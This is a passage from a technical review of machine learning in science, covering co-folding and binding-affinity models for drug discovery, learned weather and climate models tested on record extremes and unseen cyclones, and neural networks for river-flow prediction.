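More varied data would probably help. The models did better on ligands with over a hundred close relatives in the training data, such as the helper molecules that many different proteins use. But the newer model Boltz-2 trained on more than 25,000 additional recent archive entries, which made more of the test complexes familiar without noticeably improving its predictions for unfamiliar ones.

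### Destroying the pocket

Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025), in *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, changed the pocket itself. If a model has learned why a ligand binds, its prediction should change when the reason for binding disappears. Their main example was CDK2, an enzyme that binds the negatively charged molecule ATP, partly through positively charged amino acids in its pocket. They altered the 11 amino acids that touch ATP in three ways:

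1. They replaced all of them with glycine, the smallest amino acid, which removes nearly everything that held ATP in place.
2. They replaced all of them with phenylalanine, whose bulky rings fill the pocket.
3. They replaced each one with an amino acid of very different size and polarity.

With glycine, all four co-folding models still placed ATP in the same position. With phenylalanine, two of the models still put ATP entirely inside the pocket, and some predictions had atoms on top of one another. In physical simulations, ATP was bound 61 per cent of the time in the natural enzyme, 42 per cent with glycine and never in the other two cases. The models' predictions were therefore defensible for glycine but not for the blocked pockets.

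The researchers then made the same changes to 285 complexes and ran AlphaFold 3 on them. More than half of the complexes it had originally predicted correctly kept the same ligand pose, whichever change the researchers made.

The likely reason is the models' reliance on the evolutionary record, which worked so well for predicting protein shapes. A search for relatives of the altered protein probably returns the same sequences as before, so most of the model's input doesn't change. The models also had little chance to learn what prevents binding, because the structures they train on show ligands that did bind.

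The models did respond to some chemical changes, however. In another test, Masters and colleagues added methyl groups to glucose one at a time, which blocks the hydrogen bonds that hold it in its enzyme. AlphaFold 3 gradually moved the glucose out of the pocket. Chai-1 moved it out after the first methyl group, which was too early, because in the simulations the glucose was still bound 81 per cent of the time. That figure fell to 6 per cent after the second methyl group.

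### Predicting how strongly a drug binds

A correct pose does not tell a chemist whether a molecule will make a useful drug, which also depends on how tightly it binds. The usual measure is the dissociation constant K_d, the concentration of ligand at which half of the pockets are occupied. It corresponds to a free energy of binding

ΔG = RT ln K_d

where R is the gas constant, T is the temperature and K_d is in moles per litre. At room temperature, a molecule that binds ten times as tightly has a free energy about 1.4 kilocalories per mole lower, so even small errors in energy matter.

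Much of the early evidence that neural networks could predict binding strength came from PDBbind, a collection of protein-ligand complexes with measured binding strengths. Researchers trained on most of it and tested on CASF, a benchmark drawn from the same collection. Li, Guan and colleagues (2024), in *Leak Proof PDBBind*, pointed out that PDBbind's subsets contain very similar proteins and ligands, and prepared a cleaner split. *Resolving data bias improves generalization in binding affinity prediction* (2025) introduced CleanSplit, which compares the structures of complexes and removes training examples that are too similar to the test set or to each other. When the researchers retrained leading models on CleanSplit, the scores dropped substantially, because data leakage had inflated them, as it has in many other sciences. The researchers' own network, which uses transfer learning from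 language models, kept its high score, so it is possible to learn from PDBbind without leakage.

The most accurate physics-based rival is *free energy perturbation* (FEP), which compares two similar ligands, A and B. Simulating a ligand as it enters and leaves a pocket takes too long, so the simulation gradually turns A into B instead, once in the pocket and once in water. The difference in binding strength is

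ΔΔG = ΔG(A → B in the pocket) − ΔG(A → B in water)

Each transformation consists of many small steps. For each step, the program simulates the moving atoms and records how much the energy of each snapshot would change, ΔU, if the next step's energy formula replaced the current one. The free energy of the step is then

ΔG = −kT ln ⟨e^(−ΔU/kT)⟩

where k is Boltzmann's constant and the brackets denote an average over the snapshots.

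This equation is exact only if the energies are correct and there are enough snapshots. In practice, force fields are approximate, and a protein may take longer to change shape than it is practical to simulate. FEP needs a good starting structure, and it does poorly on some types of protein unless an expert prepares the simulation. It also takes too much computation for chemists to run it on a library of a million molecules.

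### Boltz-2 against simulation

*Boltz-2* (Passaro, Corso and colleagues, 2025) presented a co-folding model that also predicts binding strength. The model was trained on about 1.2 million measured binding strengths and some two million records of molecules that failed to bind. On four well-studied proteins, its predictions had an average correlation of 0.66 with experiment, which approached the accuracy of free energy perturbation (FEP), and it ran more than 1,000 times faster. In a blind CASP test with 140 protein–ligand pairs, it would have beaten every team that took part.

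Passaro and colleagues removed proteins from the binding-strength training data if their sequences were at least 90 per cent identical to a protein in the FEP benchmarks. Škrinjar and colleagues found that even a stricter limit of 40 per cent lets through many proteins with the same pocket and way of binding. Eight private data sets at Recursion, a drug company that helped to develop Boltz-2, provided a harder test. The correlation exceeded 0.55 on three of them, but performance was limited on the other five.

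Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of AI Methods in Drug Discovery*, ran Boltz-2 on 38,482 compounds for two proteins and concluded that it lacks the precision to identify promising drug candidates. Its predictions correlated only weakly to moderately with binding energies from ESMACS, a simulation method the group had developed. For Boltz-2's top 100 compounds for each protein, its predictions showed no significant correlation with more careful simulations. One of the researchers, Peter Coveney, had argued in 2016 that big data need big theory.

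This conclusion goes further than the comparison supports. ESMACS energies are themselves predictions, and an AI system had designed many of the compounds to score well on ESMACS, which may have favoured molecules that score well because of its errors. A correlation within the top 100 is also hard to achieve, because those compounds all have similar Boltz-2 scores. The study does give a useful idea of the difference in computing time. Boltz-2 took about 75 seconds per compound on one graphics processor, while the careful simulations took up to about 47 processor-hours, roughly 2,000 times as long, although on different hardware.

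*BoltzOmics* instead compared Boltz-2's predictions with laboratory measurements for four proteins and their mutants. On the normal proteins, the average correlation was about 0.75, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 for docking programs. On the mutants, it fell to between 0.48 and 0.60, still above the 0.36 to 0.40 or so for docking. Boltz-2's weakness on mutants fits what Masters and colleagues found with altered pockets, and it matters in medicine because mutations can make a drug stop working.

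### New results on unfamiliar complexes

The strongest evidence that learned models can get past these limits came in February 2026 from DeepMind's drug-discovery spin-off. Isomorphic Labs (2026) reported that its new system, IsoDDE, succeeded on about 50 per cent of the Runs N' Poses complexes least similar to the training data, compared with about 23 per cent for AlphaFold 3. IsoDDE also outperformed FEP on public tests of binding strength without an experimental structure. Given only the sequence of the protein cereblon, it located a hidden pocket that experimenters had only recently discovered.

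IsoDDE still fails on half of the most unfamiliar complexes, but its results show that the steep decline in the earlier models was not a fixed limit of machine learning. The reason for the improvement is unclear because Isomorphic has not disclosed its method. In Scientific American's *‘An AlphaFold 4’—scientists marvel at DeepMind drug spin-off’s exclusive new AI*, the computational biologist Mohammed AlQuraishi calls IsoDDE "a major advance" and suspects that the team did something quite new. Diego del Alamo of the drug company Takeda says that Isomorphic had been seeking access to other companies' private structures. If those structures were in the training data, some of the test complexes may have been more familiar to the model than their scores suggest, because the scores count only public structures. Gabriele Corso, who co-developed Boltz-2, doubts that private data were essential,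 because Corso's team is still making gains with public data.

IsoDDE has not yet produced a drug that has been through clinical trials. In November, Isomorphic Labs (2026) announced $5 billion in new funding and positive preclinical results, but it had not yet started its first trials.

Open models have also done well in an independent test. *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes* tested them on 551 new structures of a single enzyme, Mac1. AlphaFold 3 placed the ligand's centre within 2.5 Å of its true position in 92 per cent of the 489 structures suitable for this comparison, Boltz-2 in 91 per cent and Chai-1 in 90 per cent. The docking program DOCK3.7 did so in 80 per cent, even though it started from an experimental structure of the enzyme. The co-folding models could also reproduce detailed poses of ligands unlike those in their training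 data.

This is better evidence about new ligands than about new proteins, since the hundreds of complexes all involve one enzyme. Many drug projects are in the same situation, because chemists often test hundreds of molecules on the same protein. Co-folding models fine-tuned on data from such a project can do even better. In a 2025 competition on two coronavirus proteases, the organisers supplied 770 structures of similar ligands, and fine-tuned versions of Boltz-1 and AlphaFold 3 took the top six places. Across a wider range of proteins, *Assessing the potential of deep learning for protein–ligand docking* finds that co-folding generally beats docking but still has trouble with new kinds of pose.

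### Adding physics to the models

One way to make up for scarce experiments is to train on simulations. Boltz-2 learned from three large collections of simulated molecular motion as well as from experimental structures. This made it better at predicting which parts of a protein move, but it still often missed the large shape changes that binding can cause. Passaro and colleagues note that the simulated data set was relatively small and that they added it late in training. Errors in the simulations' force fields also carry over to the model, so more simulated data would help only up to a point.

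Another way is to steer the model while it generates a structure. At each step, the program computes a penalty U for clashes, wrong handedness and other physical errors, then nudges the atoms in the direction that reduces it:

new positions = old positions − η∇U

where η sets the size of the nudge. The model needs no retraining. In Škrinjar's tests, 23 per cent of the unsteered predictions had atoms of the protein and ligand too close together, and 16 per cent had the wrong handedness. Boltz-1x, a steered version of Boltz-1, fixed most of these errors. It was no better at finding the right pose for an unfamiliar ligand, however. The penalty rules out impossible structures, but a ligand can usually fit into a pocket in many physically possible ways, and the penalty doesn't determine which one is right.

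Researchers can also build physics into the part of a model that estimates binding strength. *Physical priors improve performance of structure-based binding affinity models* reports gains from this approach, using a version of PDBbind split to limit leakage.

Learned force fields put a neural network inside a physical simulation. A classical force field treats bonds roughly as springs and gives each atom a fixed charge. Quantum mechanical calculations are more accurate but far too slow for simulating a whole protein. Researchers therefore calculate quantum energies for many small groups of atoms and train a network to reproduce them. The network predicts the energy E, and the simulation obtains the forces from its slope, F = −∇E. The laws of motion and the free energy equations stay the same.

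Predicting energies is a more promising task for machine learning than predicting poses directly. Researchers can compute new examples as needed, much as in the orbit experiments, and an atom's energy depends mostly on its neighbours, so a network can learn a lot about large molecules from small ones. But more accurate energies don't solve the problem of slow protein movements. A learned force field usually takes longer to run than a classical one, so the same amount of computing produces fewer snapshots.

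For now, the easiest way to combine the two approaches is to use them one after the other. Passaro and colleagues used Boltz-2 to rank 460,160 commercially available molecules for the protein TYK2, then ran free energy simulations on the top ten. The simulations predicted that eight of the ten would bind, and that none of ten randomly chosen molecules would. The team had no laboratory measurements for these molecules, but for known TYK2 ligands, the simulation results correlated with experiment at 0.95.

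## Weather and climate: the same data, two different questions

Weather forecasters, unlike drug researchers, have a nearly complete record of what they want to predict. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) has reconstructed the state of the whole atmosphere, hour by hour, over several decades. Neural networks trained on this record now beat the best physical models at most kinds of weather forecast. The record is much less useful for predicting the climate of a warmer world, because it contains only a single, small warming.

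### How past weather becomes training data

Nobody measures the whole atmosphere. Weather stations are dense in Europe and rare at sea, and satellites measure radiation instead of temperature or wind. A *reanalysis* fills the gaps by combining past observations with a physical weather model. The model forecasts a few hours ahead, a program corrects the forecast toward the new observations, and the corrected state becomes the starting point for the next forecast. For a single temperature, the correction is

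corrected value = forecast + K × (observation − forecast), with K = σ_f² / (σ_f² + σ_o²)

where σ_f and σ_o are the typical errors of the forecast and the observation. Suppose the model forecasts 20 °C with a typical error of 1 °C, and a thermometer reads 22 °C with a typical error of 0.5 °C. Then K is 0.8, and the reanalysis records 21.6 °C. Real systems correct millions of values together, so a pressure reading also adjusts the wind nearby.

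ECMWF's reanalysis, ERA5, divides the globe into about a million grid cells. Most machine-learning weather models train on the years since 1979, and 39 years of data at four snapshots a day is about 57,000 snapshots. Weather two weeks apart is nearly unrelated, so by a strict count those years contain only about a thousand independent states of the globe. But each state includes many separate storms, fronts and heatwaves that follow the same physics, and the next snapshot shows how each of them developed, so a model has plenty of data for learning how weather changes over a few hours.

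The learned forecasters contain no equations of motion, but they still depend on physical models, which shaped their training data and usually supply the starting state for each forecast. ECMWF's learned system, AIFS, starts from the output of its physical system, IFS. In 2026, ECMWF found that its AIFS ensemble did worse when it started from the output of an improved version of IFS. The upgrade was a distribution shift for AIFS, so ECMWF trained a new version partly on data from the new IFS and introduced both systems on the same day in May.

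### Where learned forecasts lead

A physical weather model uses equations to calculate how air moves, warms and cools, and how water condenses. A typical machine learning model instead uses a single neural network to predict the state of the atmosphere six hours ahead from its current state. Forecasters feed each prediction back into the network, so a ten-day forecast takes forty passes. The whole forecast runs in minutes on a single graphics processor, whereas a physical model needs a supercomputer.

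Small errors in the starting state grow quickly, so weather services run an *ensemble*, dozens of forecasts that show the range of possible weather. A standard score for an ensemble is the continuous ranked probability score:

CRPS = average of |xᵢ − y| − ½ × average of |xᵢ − xⱼ|

where y is the outcome and the x's are the forecasts in the ensemble. The first term penalises forecasts far from the outcome. The second gives credit for spread, so a forecaster gains nothing by pretending to be certain. Lower scores are better.

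*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compares two learned ensembles from Google DeepMind with ECMWF's physical ensemble for 2022. For temperatures over land three days ahead, the CRPS, an error measure for probabilistic forecasts, was 25 per cent lower for WeatherNext 2 than for the physical ensemble, and 17 per cent lower for GenCast. A simple statistical correction of the physical ensemble, with six fitted parameters for each grid cell and lead time, lowered its CRPS by 14 per cent, more than half of the gap to WeatherNext 2. Weather services normally apply such corrections before they publish a forecast, so the raw comparison exaggerates what the public gains from the learned models.

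Physical models can also benefit from more fitting to data. Haiden (2026) compared the forecasts of several weather services for the winter of 2025–26 and found that the German service, DWD, generally led on surface temperature because it adjusts its model's parameters adaptively. ECMWF plans to add tuned parameters to an upcoming version of IFS.

Wind is harder for the learned systems. ECMWF's *AIFS ENS becomes operational* reports that the first AIFS ensemble beat the physical one on temperature at weather stations at every lead time, and on rainfall in the first half of the forecast, but the physical ensemble was better on wind speed. *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025) reports that simple physical constraints on the network's output substantially improved its precipitation forecasts.

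Forecasts of tropical cyclones show the same strengths and weaknesses. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) tested FGN, the model behind WeatherNext 2, on storms from 2025. For about 90 per cent of the 41 storms compared, FGN gave a higher probability to the storm's actual positions than ECMWF's physical ensemble did. But FGN's peak winds were too weak, while the physical ensemble's were about right. ERA5 underestimates the strongest winds in cyclones, and FGN's storms resembled ERA5's in intensity even after further training on sharper data.

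### Removing the strongest storms from the training data

FGN had many strong cyclones in its training data, so its success in 2025 doesn't show that a network can forecast a storm stronger than any it was trained on. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, tested this by removing storms. They worked with FourCastNet, an early learned forecaster that is cheap to train, and prepared five training sets from ERA5 for 1979–2015:

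- all the data;
- the data without any snapshot in which air pressure at sea level fell below 988 hectopascals (hPa) in the tropics, which removed roughly all cyclones of categories 3 to 5 and a quarter of the snapshots;
- a control set of the same size that kept all the strong cyclones and lost other snapshots at random;
- two sets that lost the strong cyclones of only one ocean basin, either the western Pacific or the North Atlantic.

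They trained five networks on each set, then tested all 25 on 20 category 5 cyclones from 2018–2023, with 51 slightly different starting states for each storm. In ERA5, category 5 corresponds to a pressure below about 970 hPa.

The networks trained on all the data and on the control set forecast the storms fairly well, though somewhat too weak. The networks trained without strong cyclones forecast pressures that barely fell below 980 hPa. When a forecast started from a storm already stronger than any in their training data, they predicted that it would weaken. In 2023, Hurricane Lee's winds increased by 140 kilometres an hour in a day. Nearly all the forecasts from the first two groups had it reaching category 5, while every forecast from the networks trained without strong cyclones had it weakening at first.

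The problem would not have shown up in the usual scores. All three groups were about equally accurate on global weather and on weak cyclones. The networks trained without strong cyclones also predicted the paths of the category 5 storms about as well as the networks trained on all the data. A storm's path depends mostly on large-scale winds, which are not rare.

The networks trained without strong cyclones from one basin forecast that basin's storms much better than the networks trained without any strong cyclones. They forecast that every storm would intensify, many to pressures well below 970 hPa. For 3 of the 13 storms in the western Pacific, they did as well as the networks trained on all the data. Winter storms outside the tropics did not make up for the missing tropical cyclones, although their pressure can fall just as low. Winter storms get their energy from contrasts between warm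 and cold air, whereas tropical cyclones get it from condensing water vapour, so wind and pressure are related differently in the two kinds of storm.

Requiring the network to obey physics might seem an obvious remedy. In a strong cyclone, above the layer of air near the surface, the inward pull of low pressure nearly balances the outward effects of rotation:

g ∂Z/∂r = V²/r + fV

where Z is the height of a surface of constant pressure, r is the distance from the centre, V is the wind speed around it, g is the acceleration due to gravity, and f accounts for the Earth's rotation. With a wind of 50 metres per second at 50 kilometres from the centre, the surface must rise by about 5 metres for every kilometre outward. FourCastNet's cyclones broke this rule within about 200 kilometres of the centre. But the networks trained on all the data broke it about as badly as the others and still forecast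 category 5 storms. Breaking the rule therefore doesn't explain the failure, and enforcing it may not help.

Sun and colleagues think training on strong storms generated by physical models is more promising. Hakim and Agrawal (2026), in *Gray Swan Factory*, describe a related way to create unprecedented storms. They used gradient descent through a weather model to find small changes to the starting state of Hurricane Fiona (2022) that would turn it toward the US East Coast, as Hurricane Sandy turned in 2012. The resulting storm's central pressure was more than 20 hPa lower than Sandy's. Storms made this way are useful for training only if the weather model is realistic at such extremes.

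### Record-breaking heat, cold and wind

Unprecedented weather is becoming common. In the summer of 2026, several countries in central and northern Europe broke their all-time temperature records (Magnusson, 2026, *Forecasting the European heatwaves of May to July 2026*). In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) tested whether learned forecasters can handle such events. They defined a record as the most extreme value in ERA5 from 1979 to 2017 for each calendar month in each land grid cell outside Antarctica. The weather in 2020 broke these records 162,751 times for heat, 32,991 times for cold and 53,345 times for wind. One heatwave can break records in many neighbouring cells, so the number of independent events is much smaller.

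Zhang and colleagues compared GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, three learned models that issue a single forecast, with ECMWF's high-resolution physical forecast, HRES. The learned models were usually more accurate over all days, but HRES had smaller errors on record-breaking events at almost every lead time. The learned models forecast too few records, and the further the temperature rose above the previous heat record, the more they underestimated it. The researchers inferred that the models' forecasts have a soft cap near the most extreme values in their training data.

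Two replies appeared in October 2026, from Wessel and colleagues and from Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*. Both point out that a network trained to minimise squared error predicts the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose tomorrow's temperature is uncertain, with a normal distribution around 38 °C and a standard deviation of 2 °C, and the old record is 40 °C. A perfect forecast of the average is 38 °C, whatever happens. If we look only at the days that turned out hot, this perfect forecast seems to have a cap:

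| Days included | Share of days | Average temperature | Average underestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 38.0 °C | 0.0 °C |
| Above 40 °C | 16% | 41.1 °C | 3.1 °C |
| Above 42 °C | 2.3% | 42.7 °C | 4.7 °C |
| Above 44 °C | 0.13% | 44.6 °C | 6.6 °C |

This explains why the error can grow with the size of the record, but not why HRES did better. A single physical forecast drawn from the same range of possibilities would also average 38 °C on the hot days, so it would underestimate the actual temperatures by just as much. HRES must have used better information, been biased toward high temperatures, or been given an easier test.

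For temperature, much of the difference seems to come from how the models were tested. Zhang and colleagues followed the usual practice of scoring the learned models against ERA5 and HRES against its own starting states. Records in one data set are often not records in the other. For 2022, Wessel and colleagues counted 622,799 heat records in ERA5 and 795,818 in the HRES data, with only 317,268 in common. Van Velthoven and colleagues repeated the 2020 comparison on a coarser grid and scored every model against the same data. Against ERA5, all three learned models beat HRES on heat and cold records two days ahead. Against the HRES data, HRES did better, as it had when Zhang and colleagues ran a similar check with versions of the learned models built for daily use. On wind records, HRES had smaller errors with either data set, so the learned models' weakness there appears to be real.

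People who issue warnings need to know how likely a record is, and an average doesn't give that probability. Van Velthoven and colleagues therefore tested four learned ensembles on records set in 2022, using a score that counts both missed records and false alarms. In two-day forecasts checked against ERA5, the learned ensembles scored 18 to 34 per cent better than ECMWF's physical ensemble on heat records and 34 to 41 per cent better on cold records. On wind records, three of them scored 16 to 19 per cent better, while the fourth, a small version of GenCast, scored 29 per cent worse. In ten-day forecasts, the lead on heat records shrank to between 2 and 10 per cent.

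For heat far beyond the old record, the two-day lead grew to more than 55 per cent. But the physical ensemble forecast such extremes about eight times as often as they occurred, so the learned ensembles gained mostly by raising fewer false alarms. Such heat occurred in only 28 cases, counting each grid cell and time separately, and in those WeatherNext 2's forecasts were 18 per cent worse than the physical ensemble's.

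Wessel and colleagues also checked the forecasts against 5,778 weather stations, so they did not have to choose between the two data sets. WeatherNext 2 scored 10 to 19 per cent better than the physical ensemble at forecasting heat records about three days ahead. Even so, about half of the station records were hotter than every forecast in the learned ensembles, and 62 to 63 per cent were hotter than every forecast in the physical one.

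These results are strong evidence against the claim that learned forecasters generally fail beyond the local record, at least for temperature. They don't contradict the cyclone experiment, because a local record is often ordinary weather somewhere else. London first reached 40 °C in July 2022, but southern Spain had been that hot before, and a network trained on the whole globe can learn from Spain, much as FourCastNet learned from cyclones in another ocean. An event stronger than any on Earth since 1979 is a harder test. Repeating Sun's experiment with one of the new ensembles would show whether it can forecast events stronger than any in its training data.

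### One history and no data from the future

Climate scientists aim to predict how averages, variability and extremes will change as greenhouse gases accumulate, not the weather on a particular day in 2080. The 57,000 snapshots provide very little data for this because they contain thousands of storms but only one gradual warming, of less than 1 °C. Many other things changed in the same decades, including air pollution and the timing of El Niño, the natural warming of the tropical Pacific that recurs every few years.

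A flexible model can easily learn a false relationship from a single historical record. *AIMIP Phase 1* (Henn, Bretherton and colleagues, 2026) compared learned climate models and did not allow carbon dioxide as an input. Its concentration has risen so steadily that a network can use it to tell the date and memorise when each major El Niño happened. Such a network would reproduce the past very well without having learned anything about how carbon dioxide affects the climate.

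Training on short forecasts also barely penalizes errors that build up slowly. If a network makes the air 0.001 °C too warm at every six-hour step, the error after ten days is 0.04 °C, which no forecaster would notice. If nothing counteracts it, the error reaches about 1.5 °C after a year, many times the warming the planet experiences in that time. Forecasters can check a weather forecast within days, but nobody can check a climate projection for 2080 in time to improve the model.

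### A straight line on ClimateBench

Physical climate models can supply data on the future, but they take so much computing that researchers can simulate only a few emissions scenarios. An *emulator* is a fast model that reproduces the results of a slow one. ClimateBench, a benchmark for emulators, provides a physical model's simulations for some emissions scenarios and tests whether an emulator can predict that model's results for another.

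The simple rival is *linear pattern scaling*, which rests on one formula:

local change = β × change in global average temperature

Each place has its own β, which researchers fit to the simulations. If β is 2.5 somewhere in the Arctic, that place warms by 5 °C when the world warms by 2 °C. The global average temperature rises roughly in proportion to the total carbon dioxide emitted.

*The impact of internal variability on benchmarking deep learning climate emulators* (2024) compares such a linear emulator with ClimaX, a foundation model with about 100 million parameters. The linear emulator was more accurate on three of the four variables, including temperature and precipitation. The temperature result makes sense because local warming in physical models is close to proportional to global warming, but the precipitation result was more surprising.

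The explanation involves *internal variability*, the natural fluctuations that differ between two simulations with identical emissions. One simulation may have an El Niño in 2050 and the other in 2052. Averaging over many simulations reduces these fluctuations, but ClimateBench averaged only three. Enough noise remained, especially in precipitation, that the deep networks fit it as if it were a response to emissions. The linear emulator was too simple to fit the noise, just as the school formula for the falling ball couldn't fit every error in the readings.

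The researchers then built new targets from 50 simulations per scenario, which cut the noise to about a quarter of its previous level. The linear emulator was still better on temperature, but a deep network could now beat it on precipitation. So the networks could learn something about precipitation that the linear emulator missed, and the original benchmark had too few simulations to show it.

### NeuralGCM step by step

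A physical model of the atmosphere has two parts. The *dynamical core* solves the equations for large-scale motion. The other part consists of approximate formulas for processes too small or complicated to compute directly, such as individual clouds. Kochkov, Yuval and colleagues (2023), in *Neural General Circulation Models for Weather and Climate*, kept the first part and replaced the second with a neural network. Their hybrid model, NeuralGCM, works as follows:

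1. A small network converts an ERA5 snapshot to the vertical levels that the dynamical core uses.
2. The core calculates how wind, temperature, pressure and moisture change under the laws of motion and the conservation of mass and energy.
3. A second network looks at one vertical column of air at a time and estimates the combined effect of clouds, radiation, turbulence and rain. It uses the same parameters for every column on Earth.
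4. The program adds the two sets of changes, moves forward by one time step and repeats steps 2 and 3.
5. A third network converts the result back to the format of ERA5.

The equations for the eastward wind u and the temperature T show how the parts fit together. Leaving out terms for the curvature of the Earth, they are

Du/Dt = fv − (1/ρ) ∂p/∂x + N_u

DT/Dt = κTω/p + N_T

where D/Dt is the rate of change in a moving parcel of air, v is the northward wind, ρ is the air's density, p is its pressure, and ω is the rate at which that pressure changes. The first equation is Newton's second law, with f again accounting for the Earth's rotation. The second describes how air warms when compressed, with κ about 0.29. The network supplies only N_u and N_T, the effects of everything else.

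Nobody has measurements of N_u and N_T to train on, so Kochkov and colleagues trained the network *through the solver*. If x is the state of the atmosphere, F the known equations and N the network, each step is

x(next) = x + Δt × [F(x) + N(x)]

The program runs many such steps, compares the result with ERA5 and works backward through them to find how each network parameter affected the final error. This requires a solver whose operations all have derivatives the computer can calculate. Standard weather models don't have one, so the team wrote a new one. Hydrologists train some hybrid river models the same way. The method uses the equations to compute every prediction, rather than just penalizing the network for breaking them.

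Training through many steps matters because errors compound. Suppose the network makes the wind 1 per cent too strong at each six-hour step. After five days, or 20 steps, the wind is 22 per cent too strong and the squared error is nearly 500 times as large as after one step, so training penalises the mistake far more heavily. According to *Benchmarking Regional Thermodynamic Trends in an AI emulator, ACE2* (2025), NeuralGCM's training started with six-hour forecasts and extended them to five days.

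The resulting model was about as accurate as the best purely learned forecasters of its time for up to ten days, and its ensemble was competitive with ECMWF's physical ensemble for up to fifteen days. Given the observed sea temperatures, a coarse version could also simulate 40 years and reproduce the observed warming of the air. However, only 22 of 37 such runs remained stable for all 40 years.

*Hierarchical Testing of a Hybrid Machine Learning-Physics Global Atmosphere Model* (2026) describes how later users have made the model more stable by holding global average surface pressure constant. This adds a little more physics, because surface pressure measures the weight of the air above, and the total weight of the atmosphere hardly changes.

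When Kochkov and colleagues raised sea temperatures by 1 or 2 °C, NeuralGCM responded much as physical models do. With a 4 °C increase, its simulated climate drifted unrealistically, and they state that the model does not extrapolate to substantially different climates.

### Hybrids and pure emulators in a warmer world

By 2026, Henn and colleagues could compare eight learned climate models, including two new versions of NeuralGCM, with an established physical model. The learned components could be trained only on ERA5 data up to 2014, and every model was given the observed sea temperatures through 2024. The learned models usually had smaller average errors than the physical one. NeuralGCM reproduced the strong warming of 2015–2024 well, but so did ArchesWeather, which has no equations of motion. Three other purely learned models underestimated the warming. This was a fairly easy test of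 warming, because the sea temperatures already contained most of the signal.

Henn and colleagues then asked for simulations with the oceans 2 and 4 °C warmer, and the models' predictions diverged. No observations exist to show which prediction is right, and physical models give only a plausible range.

NeuralGCM's equations of motion would hold in any climate, but its network for clouds and radiation was trained only on recent decades, and clouds are among the largest uncertainties in how much the planet will warm. The model also has no input for greenhouse gases and must be given sea temperatures, so it can't project the effect of emissions on its own. *Examining Fast Radiatively Driven Responses Using Machine-Learning Weather Emulators* (2026) tries to get around this by connecting learned models to an established physical radiation code, which does respond to carbon dioxide. Connecting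 the code to NeuralGCM is awkward because it needs land surface temperatures, which the tested version of NeuralGCM doesn't produce.

Purely learned emulators can avoid much of the extrapolation if they train on physical simulations of warmer climates. A world 4 °C warmer is then inside the training range, and the emulator can fill in scenarios between the simulated ones with very little computation. But it also learns the physical model's errors, and training on more simulations from the same model won't remove them. It also may not give reliable statistics for events rarer than any in its training data. Sun and colleagues raise this problem for emulators in general, and it matters because estimating rare extremes with little computation is one of the main reasons to build them. Linear pattern scaling has a narrower range of uses because it works only while local changes stay proportional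 to global warming. They stop being proportional where, for example, sea ice disappears and the extra warming from its loss levels off.

Some newer hybrids replace less of the physical model. *Improved Precipitation Variability in the Community Atmosphere Model* (2026) describes a climate model in which a network replaces only the formulas for deep convection, the rising air that produces thunderstorms. The network learned from a global simulation detailed enough to compute storms directly. Over many tropical land areas, the hybrid moved the daily peak in rainfall from around midday in the original model to late afternoon, when it actually occurs. It also reduced the errors in light and extreme rain. Learned formulas may still need adjusting to work with the rest of the model. *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (2026) notes that another hybrid, ICON-A, matched observations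 better after researchers recalibrated the learned formulas together with the existing ones.

Researchers can also rerun a detailed simulation with a warmer ocean, which they can't do with a reanalysis. The network could then learn how thunderstorms behave in that climate, while the rest of the model still relied on physics.

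## River flow: a case where the learned model beat the theory

Weather forecasters have equations of motion that hold for every parcel of air, but hydrologists have nothing as reliable for a river. They know how water moves through a column of soil, but a river collects water from a whole *basin*, the land that drains into it, and the soil, slope and plants vary across it. In 2019, a neural network without any hydrological equations predicted the flow of rivers it had no flow data for, and it was usually more accurate than a standard model fitted to each of those rivers. Since then, adding theory to the network has rarely made it more accurate, except perhaps in extreme floods.

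### Buckets and calibration

A *rainfall–runoff model* predicts a river's flow from the weather over its basin. Many are *conceptual models*, a simple kind of mechanistic model that treats the basin as a few connected stores of water, or buckets. The simplest has one bucket:

daily change in S = rain − evaporation − S/k

where S is the stored water, expressed as a depth over the whole basin, and S/k is the outflow. A bucket that holds 100 millimetres with k = 50 days releases 2 millimetres a day. For a basin of 100 square kilometres, that is about 2.3 cubic metres per second.

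Acuña Espinoza, Loritz and colleagues (2024), in *To bucket or not to bucket?*, use a more typical model with one store for snow, one for soil and three that drain at different speeds. The soil store passes on this share of the water that enters it:

(soil water / maximum soil water)^β

If β is 2, half-full soil passes on a quarter of the rain and full soil passes on all of it. The same storm can therefore cause a flood in a wet month and almost nothing in a dry one.

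Nobody can measure the maximum soil water of a whole basin, so hydrologists *calibrate* the model. They try many values for its parameters (eight in this model) and keep the ones that best reproduce several years of measured flow. The usual score is the Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency:

NSE = 1 − Σ(predicted − observed)² / Σ(observed − average observed)²

A perfect model has a Nash-Sutcliffe efficiency (NSE) of 1, and a model that always predicts the river's average flow has an NSE of 0. Suppose a river carries 1, 2, 9 and 4 units on four days, and a model predicts 1, 3, 7 and 4. The squared errors add up to 5 and the squared differences from the average of 4 add up to 38, so the NSE is 1 − 5/38, or about 0.87. Four fifths of the squared error comes from the flood day, so the score depends heavily on high flows.

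Calibration requires a flow record, and many rivers have no gauge. For those rivers, hydrologists have to borrow parameters from similar basins or fit one set of rules to a whole region, which usually makes predictions much less accurate. Kratzert, Klotz and colleagues (2019), in *Towards learning universal, regional, and local hydrological behaviors via machine learning*, point out that the parameters interact. For example, deep soil with few pores can hold as much water as shallow soil with many. Because different combinations of values can fit the same record (an identifiability problem), it is hard to know which would suit an ungauged river.

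### One network for 531 rivers

Kratzert and colleagues trained a single network on 531 basins across the United States. For each day's flow, it received 270 days of rainfall, temperature, sunlight and humidity, along with 27 fixed facts about the basin, such as its elevation, soil and forest cover. They used a *long short-term memory* network (LSTM), which keeps a list of memory cells and updates each one every day:

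c(today) = f × c(yesterday) + i × g

h(today) = o × tanh(c(today))

Here c is the content of the cell and h is what the rest of the network receives from it. The network computes f, i, o and g from the day's inputs and the previous day's h. The first three are "gates", whose values between 0 and 1 control how much the cell keeps, takes in and gives out.

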